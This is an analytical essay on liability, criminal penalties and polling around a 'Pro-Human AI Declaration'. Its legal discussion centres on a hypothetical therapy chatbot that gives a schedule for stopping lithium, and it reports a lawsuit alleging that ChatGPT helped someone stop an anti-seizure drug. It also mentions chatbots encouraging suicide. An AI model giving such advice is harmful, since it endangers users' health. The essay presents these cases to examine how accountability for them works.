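Harm from an AI model is often harder to trace than harm from a car. A model can give different answers to the same question, and the developer may have replaced it before anyone sues. Several companies may have changed how it behaves, and no one can read the reason for an answer from the model's parameters. The harm usually also depends on a person's decision to follow the answer, and that decision can have many causes.

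### A therapy chatbot gives bad advice

Suppose a clinic offers its patients a therapy chatbot that a start-up built on a large developer's model. A patient with bipolar disorder says that lithium makes her feel dull. The chatbot praises her self-knowledge and gives her a schedule for stopping. She follows it, becomes manic and breaks her leg in a car crash.

A real lawsuit makes a similar claim. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over her death. They allege that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of an anti-seizure drug from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). No court has tested the allegation.

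Under present law, the broken leg helps the patient with the first step, showing that the developer owed her a duty. Companies generally have a duty to avoid causing foreseeable physical injury, but have a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If she had only spent her savings while manic, she might have had no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole".

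She must then show what a reasonable company would have done differently. The companies hold the test results, and she will probably need an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan expects that a plaintiff with such a bad transcript would usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the cost of finding it could reduce her settlement or stop her from suing.

Causation may be the hardest step. Many patients stop taking lithium without any encouragement. If 30% of similar patients stop within a year anyway, and 50% of those who use the chatbot stop, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them to stop is

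(50 − 30) / 50 = 40%

She would lose on statistics alone, because the chatbot would have to more than double the rate to make causation more likely than not. Her best evidence would be the conversation, especially if it showed that she intended to continue until the chatbot changed her mind.

Each company would also blame the others. The developer might say that the start-up's instructions altered the model, and the start-up might say that the clinic ignored its warnings. All three could point to the patient's own choice. They might also raise a free speech defense, as Character Technologies did against Garcia. Slides from George Mason University (2026) quote the company comparing her suit to earlier suits over music, films and video games that were dismissed. The patient's strongest claim is probably against the clinic, which already owes its patients professional care.

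### The same case under the declaration

The No Liability Shield principle would stop the clinic from arguing that the chatbot, not the clinic, gave the advice. This would change little. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) recounts how Air Canada tried to avoid honouring a discount by calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity", and lost. The principle also does not address immunity that a legislature grants, which worried Nader in the Uber case.

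Developer Liability would help her more. Because it covers AI systems directly, she would no longer have to argue about whether software is a product. She would still have to prove the defect and its effect, unless the legislature shifted that burden. The declaration doesn't settle whether a company pays only if it was careless or whenever its system causes harm.

Making developers pay for harm even when they were careful can discourage them from offering useful products. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents 100 serious illnesses a year and causes five. A developer that must pay for the five, and earns little from preventing the 100, may withdraw the chatbot even though it does far more good than harm. This is partly why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which developers pay only if they were careless. To make carelessness easier to prove, he would let a jury infer it from a clear malfunction,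 such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every kind of AI harm.

Failure Transparency would make the patient's evidence easier to get. Companies would have to keep the conversation, the exact model version and the instructions it was given. An expert could then replay the conversation 1,000 times with an extra safety instruction and 1,000 times without it. If the chatbot gave the schedule 200 times without the instruction and twice with it, a jury would have good evidence that a simple precaution could have prevented the harm. The test would not explain what happened inside the model, but courts rarely need that explanation.

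Independent Safety Standards would let outside experts require safety tests, which lawsuits cannot do. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because plaintiffs can use whatever they find. With required testing, a start-up could no longer avoid an embarrassing record by never testing its chatbot on patients taking lithium. Public Citizen has pressed the same demand on larger companies. Its *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* reports that dozens of them warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Branch then told Common Dreams that a threat so serious also justified "binding rules" for the companies creating it.

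### A doctor's or lawyer's duties for software

Under AI Loyalty, the therapy chatbot would have to meet "all" of a therapist's duties. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a financial trustee, must put the client's interests before their own. The duty of care would require the chatbot to recognise the danger and send the patient to whoever prescribed the lithium. Informed consent would require it to explain the risks and alternatives before she decided. If a drug company was paying the start-up to recommend its product, the chatbot would have to disclose this.

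Mandated reporting is harder to transfer to AI services. Therapists have to report suspected child abuse, and in many states they must act if a patient threatens someone. A service with 10 million conversations a week that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would send out 10,000 false reports. A human would have to review them before they went out, so strangers would read what users thought was private.

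A law firm generally cannot represent both sides in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, but one AI model may advise both on the same evening. If the two conversations share no information, the landlord and tenant are perhaps more like clients of two lawyers who attended the same university. A regulator could reasonably allow this but forbid the company that runs the model from using one side's secrets to help the other.

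The principle applies to systems "performing functions" in these professions, which may include a general chatbot when asked about medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a similar argument from Wan's parents, who claim that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. If every health question triggered a doctor's duties, developers might make their chatbots refuse most of them, and people who cannot afford a doctor would lose the most. A narrower rule could cover products sold for treatment and any advice tailored to one person's prescription.

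### Criminal penalties for executives

The declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems" or for systems that cause "catastrophic harm". The clinic's patient is an adult, and an injury to one person would hardly count as catastrophic harm, so nobody in her case would face prosecution. A legislature could borrow the definition in California's frontier AI law, which describes a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

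The principle doesn't specify a state of mind, and other industries offer several models:

| State of mind | Precedent |
|---|---|
| None beyond having the power to prevent the offence | In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, a supermarket president, over rats in a food warehouse. He was fined $250. Two egg-company executives later received three months in jail under the same doctrine. |
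| Awareness of a serious risk, and conduct far below a reasonable standard | A British law of 2013 threatens senior bankers with up to seven years in prison if their decision makes a bank fail. |
| Intent or knowledge | Stewart Parnell, a peanut company's chief executive, received 28 years in 2015 for knowingly shipping food contaminated with salmonella. |

The Park doctrine would be harsh for AI, because even careful developers cannot predict everything a model will do. Requiring intent would exempt an executive who released a model after seeing test results showing that it could help people build a biological weapon. The British standard fits that case best, though prosecutors do not appear to have convicted anyone under it.

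Any offence based on what an executive knew also gives executives a reason to avoid finding out. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the tests and making it a crime to falsify or conceal the results. US law already treats company accounts in a similar way. Since 2002, chief executives have had to certify them, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years. Prosecutors can prove that an executive signed a false certificate much more easily than they can prove that an executive decided to risk catastrophe.

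### Recent laws and bills

Legislatures have acted on several of these principles, though usually in a weaker form. Ramakrishnan lists many of the US laws and bills in the table.

| Principle | Closest law or bill | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| No Liability Shield | California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Almost the same: defendants cannot argue that AI acted autonomously |
| Developer Liability | AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress in 2025 | More detailed: people could sue developers under product liability rules |
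| Independent Safety Standards | California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act | Weaker: the largest developers write their own safety plans |
| Failure Transparency | The EU's new Product Liability Directive | Stronger in court: judges can order companies to disclose evidence |
| AI Loyalty | California's AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Much weaker: AI may not imply that it holds a health-care licence |
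| Personal Liability | None of the laws above | The California and New York frontier laws rely on civil fines against companies |

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require proof of carelessness. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This would help the clinic's patient more than anything in the declaration. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability that would have eased the burden of proof in negligence cases.

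Some members of Congress want to reduce AI companies' legal obligations instead. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from many lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published enough about how their systems work. Under her bill, the clinic might have to pay damages for the lithium advice while the model's developer paid nothing. Senator Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. No Corporate Welfare would forbid those waivers.

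### Would heavy liability favour the largest firms?

The Project Liberty Institute, which promotes technology that gives people control of their own data, strongly supported the declaration's vision in its note in the Future of Life Institute's list of endorsers. It wanted provisions on liability and competition elaborated but did not specify which ones. On liability, the obvious gaps are whether fault matters, who pays when several companies contributed to a harm, and what happens to volunteers who publish a free model. On competition, the declaration opposes monopolies but has no measure to help smaller rivals, such as a right for users to move their data to them.

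The two subjects may conflict. Safety tests, lawyers and insurance cost much the same for a small company as for a large one. A $5 million testing programme would take half of a start-up's $10 million annual revenue, but only 0.05% of a larger company's $10 billion. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found some evidence of this effect after Europe's privacy law came into force in 2018. Within a week, websites were using fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated.

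Consumer advocates can reply that damages, unlike testing costs, grow with the harm a company does. A start-up with 10,000 users will usually injure far fewer people than a company with a billion. Exempting the start-up would leave the patient with the broken leg to pay instead. Legislatures can also set thresholds. California's frontier law reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

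The reply is weaker for rare disasters. One large verdict could bankrupt a start-up that had been reasonably careful, and a company with little money has less to lose by being careless. Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, would help with both problems if insurers charged safer companies less. Lawmakers could also require a large developer to cover claims against small firms that build on its model when the fault is in the model.

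## The case against the declaration

Opponents of the declaration object to much more than the cost of its liability rules, though few have attacked it by name. When the declaration launched, Dawn reported that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regard FLI's work as "AI doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China. That criticism was of FLI in general. Most of the other arguments also come from disputes over AI regulation, FLI's earlier letters or the "pro-human" label, and they apply to the declaration only where it makes the same demands.

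### Rules that cost lives

The investor Marc Andreessen put the case for light regulation most harshly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. He wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that preventing AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". If a new medical system would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a six-month review before release would result in 5,000 deaths that the system could have prevented. No politician would be held responsible for their deaths, because nobody could identify the victims.

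Drug regulation offers some evidence for this. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market fell by more than half after Congress tightened the rules in 1962. The declaration calls for developers to test chatbots "like drugs", so its signers have to accept this comparison. But Congress acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that had injured thousands of babies, mostly in countries that had approved it. In the example above, the review would break even with a 5% chance of catching a flaw that would have killed 100,000 people.

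Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that AI could raise growth across the economy and improve people's health if the United States chose a "pro-innovation" policy (Thierer 2024). At a later House hearing, he warned that "overzealous European regulation" and excessive mandates from states such as California could squeeze American developers.

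The Alliance for the Future, a Washington group whose *About Us* says it formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI", disputes FLI's claim to the word "pro-human". In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring doesn't mention the declaration but complains that groups sceptical of rapid AI deployment have adopted the label. He would judge a technology by whether it expands health, knowledge, productivity and opportunity. His examples include software that spots disease earlier in medical scans, diagnostic help for rural areas without specialists, and tutoring that only rich families could once afford.

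The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supports all of those uses. *Our Position on AI* (FLI, 2024) favours AI "built to solve real human problems", and none of the declaration's 33 principles would keep a cancer-detection program off the market. A tutoring chatbot would need a mental-health test, which would take time but would not end personalised teaching.

The argument is stronger against the prohibition on superintelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If he is right, and the same cures would take decades without such systems, a long prohibition would lead to a great many deaths. The signers rarely discuss these deaths. They could reply that a system nobody controls might not produce the cures, and that new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Both points are reasons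 to expect fewer deaths from a prohibition, but not zero.

### Waiting for proof of harm

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "AI czar", thinks people are more afraid of AI than the evidence warrants, and he would leave safety to the developers. "I think this is becoming a panic," he says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (September 2026), which still described him as a top Trump adviser.

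The Alliance for the Future also wants to wait, but accepts more regulation than Sacks does. Its paper *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration* proposes to protect people from misuses "as they arise", with guardrails and repeated fixes. Lawmakers who wait know more about what they are regulating and write fewer rules against dangers that never appear.

Waiting until harm appears before acting works well when the harm is visible, limited and repairable. A lender whose software wrongly rejects applicants can correct the software and compensate them. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats after Megan Garcia's son died, which was too late for her family. Bengio and Russell think that losing control of a superintelligent system would be a mistake nobody could correct. The reasonable time to wait therefore depends on the kind of harm, so a single policy of acting early or late on all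 33 principles would be hard to defend.

Fortune answered Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI" by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Airlines do, but many economists blame safety rules for part of the steep rise in the cost of American nuclear reactors. The declaration sets no thresholds, so the rules it leads to could make AI trustworthy or unaffordable.

Sacks also attacks the motives of people who want rules. He has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors for spreading fear of AI. In Fortune (2025), the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt similarly called the movement "top down" and its number of organisations inflated. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein replied that the public mostly fears cheating, bias and job losses, not what the billionaires talk about, and that a risk doesn't become less serious because rich people believe in it. Adelstein's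 argument is stronger. FLI's money explains how the group could afford a conference and an advertising campaign, but not why a teachers' union or a bereaved parent would agree with it.

### Losing the lead to China

In June, Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could hand China the lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Losing that lead would matter for the signers' own aims, because the country with the best models will have more influence over how everyone else uses AI.

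How quickly a rule would use up the lead depends on the rule. If the two countries otherwise improve their models at the same pace, the lead lasts for

months of lead ÷ share by which the rule slows American developers

A rule that slowed them by 20% would erase a six-month lead in 30 months and a nine-month lead in 45. Three months of extra testing before every release would cut the lead to between three and six months, but no further as long as research continued during the tests. A complete halt would erase the lead in six to nine months. Requiring labels on AI-generated articles would barely slow anyone.

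China also regulates AI more strictly than the argument suggests. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules that would bar companies from designing humanlike chatbots to replace social relationships or encourage dependence, and would require a person to take over a conversation if the user talked about suicide. In an amendment to its cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, China promises to support AI research and monitor AI's risks more closely.

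Several of these rules resemble the declaration's third theme, so an American version could hardly give Chinese companies an advantage. The registration system also helps the Communist Party control what chatbots say about politics, a purpose most of the signers would reject.

Sacks also warns that Americans' pessimism could itself lose the AI race, as Bove (2026) reports in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. His worry is based on a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States said AI products do more good than harm. Such polls are hard to interpret in a country without free speech. But if these figures are accurate, the Chinese public is more optimistic even though it lives with compulsory labels and security reviews, so rules do not seem to be what makes Americans pessimistic.

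Sacks's argument is stronger on superintelligence, because Chinese developers might well continue if the United States stopped alone. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. China has not prohibited it, although the government has said since 2023 that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

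The signers' best reply is that winning this race might be worthless. If Aguirre is right that superintelligence would take power from its makers rather than give it to them, the country that built it first would also be the first to lose control. This won't persuade a government that thinks superintelligence can be controlled, and the declaration contains nothing about persuading such a government. FLI's supporters can also point out that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, among the most powerful available for AI, to Chinese customers. That decision probably helps Chinese developers more than most of the 33 principles would.

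### A distraction from present harms

Other critics want strict rules for AI companies but dislike talk of superintelligence. When FLI published its pause letter in 2023, four researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that it emphasised hypothetical dangers over the harm companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On their account, debating whether machines might take over uses up time that legislatures could spend on these harms.

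The objection that warnings about advanced AI distract from present harm fits FLI's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence much better than it fits the declaration. Only five or six of the declaration's 33 principles deal mainly with highly advanced or autonomous systems. Its second theme is concentrated power, and Bot-or-Not Labeling covers synthetic media. Critics would have more reason to complain that the declaration omits copyright and discrimination. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, dismissed warnings about machines escaping control as such a distraction, yet she signed the declaration. Her signature suggests that FLI has met at least part of this objection.

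Gebru also has a deeper disagreement with the people who warn about superintelligence. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping ideologies, among them transhumanism, which favours using technology to change human nature. According to Jacobin (2025), Torres believes many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she was mainly interested in the movement's links to eugenics, and the discussion singles out the philosopher Nick Bostrom for his connections to several of the ideologies.

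The complaint about an "influential fringe" in the declaration's preamble is very close to Torres's. But Bostrom was one of FLI's first scientific advisers, and FLI's concern with extreme risks grew out of the same circles. A critic could suspect that FLI has changed its vocabulary more than its beliefs. Even if so, the unions and churches that signed do not share those beliefs, and a rule against manipulating children would protect children whatever its author thought about the distant future.

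A related charge is that warnings about superintelligence flatter the companies by making their products seem powerful enough to end the world, and therefore worth investing in. Sacks makes a version of this charge from the right. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thought Anthropic was encouraging state rules that damaged start-ups. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that in September he went further and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated".

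Gizmodo argued that if AI executives really believe their companies' warnings that they have built something that could end the world, light regulation is an absurd response, and that in any other business the police would be involved. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an unofficial newsletter about China's technology industry, Zhou (2026) describes the American debate as a struggle over who gets to define danger, with the public absent from it.

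The charge is plausible against company executives but much weaker against the declaration. A company trying to write its own rules would hardly ask for criminal penalties for its executives and a ban on its most ambitious product, and FLI kept the large developers out of the drafting. FLI cannot stop investors from taking its warnings as a reason to buy shares, but anyone who warns about a powerful technology has that problem.

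The journalist Karen Hao objects to how people talk about AI replacing workers. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*, broadcast in May 2026, she said technology companies were dismissing people to pay for AI development, betting that they could automate the jobs later, and not because AI could already do the work. On this view, a "race to replace" gives the companies too much credit. Hao prefers to talk about protests against data centres, which she said had stalled more than $100 billion of construction in 2025 and attracted people of all political views. The declaration doesn't mention data centres, so a campaigner could find it of little use in the fight Hao considers most promising.

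Tech Policy Press argued that apocalyptic warnings about AI can help push a few people towards violence, and cited a man who threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home in April. It was discussing AI rhetoric in general. The declaration's own wording is fairly restrained, since it calls for new laws and never mentions human extinction, but some of its best-known signers use stronger language elsewhere.

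### Refusing the alliance

Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, told Nguyen that he could not foresee any opposition to the declaration from the left or the right. Few people have publicly refused to sign because of who else had signed, but that objection is easy to understand, and people have raised it before.

On the left, the concern is mostly Steve Bannon. He promoted the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election, so a progressive might well object to his name under a text that promises to "preserve self-governance". In 2018, several performers withdrew from the *New Yorker*'s festival when the magazine invited Bannon to speak, including the film director Judd Apatow, who said he would not join an event that "normalizes hate". The magazine cancelled the invitation within hours. By the same reasoning, a union leader who signs beside Bannon suggests to her members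 that he is a reasonable person to work with.

FLI has done little to reduce this concern. The declaration's website names four signers at the top of the page, and Bannon is second, after Bengio. FLI has a reason to display Bannon's name, because the unlikely combination attracts attention, but his is the name some of its allies would most like to play down.

Alliances of this kind can also help one side more than the other. In 1984 the feminists Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon worked with conservatives in Indianapolis on a law against pornography. Other feminists warned that it would strengthen people who opposed most of what feminists wanted. The courts struck down the law, so nobody learned how officials would have used it.

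Ralph Nader answered this objection before he signed, in *Unstoppable* (2014), which argued that the left and the right should work together against corporate power where they agree, such as on subsidies for big business, and keep fighting about the rest. Randi Weingarten told Nguyen that the signers formed a "key demanding coalition", a strategic alliance of opponents. Joe Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people would oppose whatever their party. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

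Cumming's claim is too strong, but Nader's argument is sound for a vote on a single bill. Bannon already had a large audience and access to the White House, so the declaration gives him respectability among scientists and union members, not power. He also appears sincere. He told Blaze Media, the company Beck founded, that AI was "the central issue of our time" and that the right's quarrels over Israel were "noise" by comparison.

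Critics on the right have focused on who is behind the coalition. The Dossier's article, one of the few to attack the declaration's origins directly, told conservatives that they were joining a project of effective altruists, whose movement tries to do good by calculation and has funded much AI safety work. A conservative could also worry about government power, because Independent Oversight would give somebody "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" AI systems. Sacks has warned that the real danger is "Orwellian" AI that tells people what those in power want them to hear, and an agency able to prohibit models could push developers to build it.

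Signers on both sides have reason to worry about who would control an AI regulator. Bannon would not trust one appointed by a Democratic president, and a progressive would not trust one appointed by Trump. The declaration calls for oversight independent of industry but does not mention independence from politicians. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president. A law could require a bipartisan board or divide the power among several agencies, but lawmakers would have to settle a disagreement that the signers postponed in order to reach any agreement.

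### Could anyone sign it?

The last objection is that the principles are broad enough for almost anyone to accept. The preamble calls for accountability "in support of human flourishing". According to an article from the America First Policy Institute, Trump's order removing barriers to American AI leadership also aims to "promote human flourishing". The Alliance for the Future wants AI with "the dignity of the individual squarely at the center", and one of its principles is that everyone can benefit from technological progress, so its members could accept the Shared Prosperity principle without changing their views.

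Shared Prosperity also tests what signing commits people to, because signatories could use it to justify opposing laws. Progressive Democrats of America, which urged Sanders to run for president in 2016, might write a law based on his proposal for the government to own shares in AI companies, so that taxpayers receive part of the profits. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks used that phrase for the plan and warned of nationalisation, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. Beck, who published *Arguing with Socialists* in 2020, might write a law that forbade government stakes and cut taxes, in the belief that competition spreads wealth better than officials do. Supporters of each law would say it shared AI's benefits broadly, but each law would forbid or undo the other.

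The Liberty principle's protection of free speech produces a similar conflict. A conservative signer could propose a law for AI filters modeled on the 2021 Texas law that bars large social networks from removing posts because of their viewpoint. A progressive signer could require the same networks to use AI filters against harassment, because people who are threatened whenever they post soon stop speaking. A network that obeyed the second law would often break the first. The Supreme Court suggested in 2024 that choosing which posts to show is protected speech, so either law might fail in court.

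Other principles commit signers to something specific. A progressive and a conservative drafting laws against AI personhood would write nearly the same sentence. Sacks could not honestly sign the Independent Oversight principle while he thinks safety is up to developers. The declaration as a whole therefore excludes some of its main opponents, so the charge that anyone could sign it is false.

Mustafa Suleyman's signature is harder for the signers to defend. In November 2025 he announced a team at Microsoft to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", and he has since signed the declaration despite its conditional ban on superintelligence. He could reply that he means systems with limited purposes that stay under human control, which FLI might not count as superintelligence. The declaration doesn't define the term, so he may be right. But if the head of an AI laboratory can sign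 the declaration's most demanding principle and keep his research programme, the public learns very little from his signature.

Signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* endorsed only its "spirit", so they can fairly say they never promised a set of bills. Weingarten told Nguyen that people have to force the government to act, and that "you start with a statement of principles". Similarly, the philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that those preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s agreed on the rights on condition that "no one asks us why". The comparison only partly helps the signers, because Maritain's colleagues disagreed about the reasons for a right, while Beck and Progressive Democrats of America would disagree about what the law should require.

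A better defence draws on Mowshowitz (2025), who thought the main use of the Statement on Superintelligence was to create common knowledge, so that people who hold a view know that others hold it too. Two senators who privately favour a limit on AI may both stay silent for fear of being alone. If they see unions, churches and well-known conservatives sign the same demand, both can speak. This works when everyone understands the demand in the same way, as with AI personhood or testing chatbots before release. Shared Prosperity does not meet that condition, because two senators who read it would still not know whether they supported the same law.

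## Do voters want these rules?

Most American voters want stricter rules for AI, and independent polls show this at least as clearly as FLI's own. But FLI's publicity overstates the support for some parts of the declaration, and few voters rank AI among the issues they care about most.

FLI polled 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, two weeks before the declaration's launch. The poll was a check on the near-unanimity of the New Orleans meeting.

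### What FLI asked and found

Voters first chose between pairs of opposed statements, one pair for each of the declaration's five themes and then a sixth that combined them all. The full questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), gives these results:

| Subject of the pair | Chose FLI's side | Chose the other side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
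| Concentrated power | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Freedom and personal data | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Company responsibility | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| All of these together | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) public summary, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), breaks down responses to the last pair by 2024 presidential vote. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 89% chose FLI's side, as did 73% of Donald Trump's. Only 14% of Trump's voters preferred fast, lightly regulated development.

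Voters then rated the principles one at a time, and agreement ranged from 66% to 85%. For the conditional ban on superintelligence, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed, and almost a quarter were not sure. FLI had not told voters what superintelligence means. For criminal penalties for executives, 77% agreed and 12% disagreed.

FLI shortened some principles for the poll. The version on personal data left out the right to delete "derived inferences", and the version on developers' liability left out the longer time limits for lawsuits. The poll therefore can't show what voters think of those demands.

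Finally, FLI showed voters two principles at a time and asked which they supported more. The published percentages are presumably the share of these matchups each principle won. Human control won 70% and the protection of children from exploitation 69%. The superintelligence ban won 43%. Preventing monopolies, sharing prosperity and limiting companies' influence over their own rules won 33% each, and democratic support for major changes came last with 30%.

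The principles that lost most of their contests were still popular. But the ranking is useful to a legislator who has time for only one or two bills. It places the concerns of parents and AI researchers above the economic demands that matter most to the progressive groups.

### The main forced-choice question

The 80% comes from the sixth pair. On its side of that pair, FLI says that AI should serve people and not replace them, that people should control powerful systems, and that society should keep AI from concentrating power. It also says that companies should make honest claims and answer for harm, that children and relationships should be safe from manipulation, and that people should have strong rights over their data.

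The opposing view is that AI should advance quickly, with freedom to build and release powerful systems. In this view, heavy rules slow innovation, protect established companies and reduce AI's benefits. Safety should come mainly from engineering and testing, markets should decide what works, and liability should be narrow.

FLI's side bundles at least seven separate goods. A voter who cared only about children's safety had a reason to choose it, even if they disliked antitrust law. The bundle did better than any of the five narrower pairs, though its three-point lead over human control could be chance. We would expect this result if different voters liked different parts of the bundle.

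The other side of the question omits the best arguments against the declaration. It describes AI's benefits only in general terms and doesn't mention new medicines or China. An opponent could tilt the question the other way by asking voters whether they prefer AI that cures diseases and keeps America ahead of China, or a federal agency that decides which software people may use.

The order of the statements may also have helped FLI. By the sixth pair, voters had read five arguments for stricter rules, and in the published questionnaire FLI's side is always Statement A. These effects are unlikely to account for a 70-point lead, but they make its exact size fairly meaningless.

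### Rating statements one at a time

Some people tend to agree with almost any statement a pollster shows them, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Agreeing with FLI's statements always meant supporting the declaration, so this habit could only raise the reported support. Pollsters can measure the effect by giving half the sample the opposite statement, such as "Companies should be free to release chatbots without safety tests", but FLI did not do this.

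The forced-choice pairs provide a rough check on agreement bias. On monopolies, 69% supported FLI's position in both the pair and the rating, while opposition was 16% in the pair and 7% in the rating. On company responsibility, support was 72% in the pair and 73% for the closest principle, while opposition was 15% and 11%, respectively. Presenting a counterargument increased opposition but barely reduced support, so agreement bias probably explains little of FLI's majority.

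Tiredness seems to have had the opposite effect. The duplicated principle on honest claims was still in FLI's list, so voters rated it twice. At first, 83% agreed that companies must describe their systems honestly. When asked again 26 questions later, 76% agreed, and strong disagreement had risen from 1% to 8%. Few people can have changed their minds about honesty within minutes, so some had probably stopped reading. This would also explain why 8% "strongly disagreed" that companies must not be allowed to exploit children.

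FLI's summary reports only the 83%. The drop matters more for comparisons between themes, because voters saw the principles on human control first and those on company accountability last. Part of the apparent preference for human control may come from that order.

### The margin of error

FLI gives a margin of error of ±4.7 percentage points. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is at most

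1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

For 1,004 people, the formula gives a margin of about ±3.1 points. FLI's margin is wider, at ±4.7 points, because it weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote to make the sample resemble the electorate, and by whether people had passed its attention checks. Counting some answers much more than others makes the results less precise. FLI's poll was about as precise as a random sample of 435 people, since n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.047)² ≈ 435.

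The results by party are even less precise. If the weighting affected both camps equally, Harris's and Trump's voters each had an effective sample of about 200, for a margin of up to ±7 points. Support for FLI's side among Trump's voters, measured at 73%, could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 79%, which is a large majority either way. Support among Harris's voters was 16 points higher, but the true gap could be as small as 8 points or as large as 24.

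This is only a little worse than usual. The AP-NORC Center (2026), which polls for the Associated Press, interviewed 1,133 adults in the same week and reported margins of error of ±4.0 points overall and ±6.4 for Republicans.

FLI used web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, so its sample was not random. The Pew Research Center points out that nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in such a sample. A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in who gets picked. Weighting can correct for having too few young people, but it can't correct for differences between those young people and others their age that the pollster hasn't measured.

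Some panel members also answer carelessly or dishonestly. FLI's attention checks included questions about invented politicians and policies. When the Pew Research Center (2020) asked about two invented websites, only 1% to 2% of people in volunteer panels claimed to use either. Such questions catch people who say yes to everything, but someone who clicks at random may well pass. FLI does not appear to have published how many people failed its checks, and it does not name the firm that ran the poll in its questionnaire or summary.

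### Figures that do not match

In the launch release, Hardin calls "Humanity must remain in control of AI" the most popular principle, with 83% agreement. But in FLI's summary, 85% agreed with another principle, that people should be able to understand, limit and override AI. Hardin ranks a principle on exploiting children second, with 77%, although several others had higher agreement. The ranking probably comes from the head-to-head contests, where these two principles came first and second, while the percentages are the agreement figures.

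The summary's opening line, that "more than eight in ten" voters want AI companies held accountable for harm, is more misleading. When FLI asked about this directly, 72% did. The higher figure seems to come from the sixth pair, where accountability was one item in a long list, and even there the result was 80%, not more. The declaration's website correctly uses 72%.

The summary also reports 77% agreement that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible, but the questionnaire's figures add up to 75%.

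### What independent pollsters found

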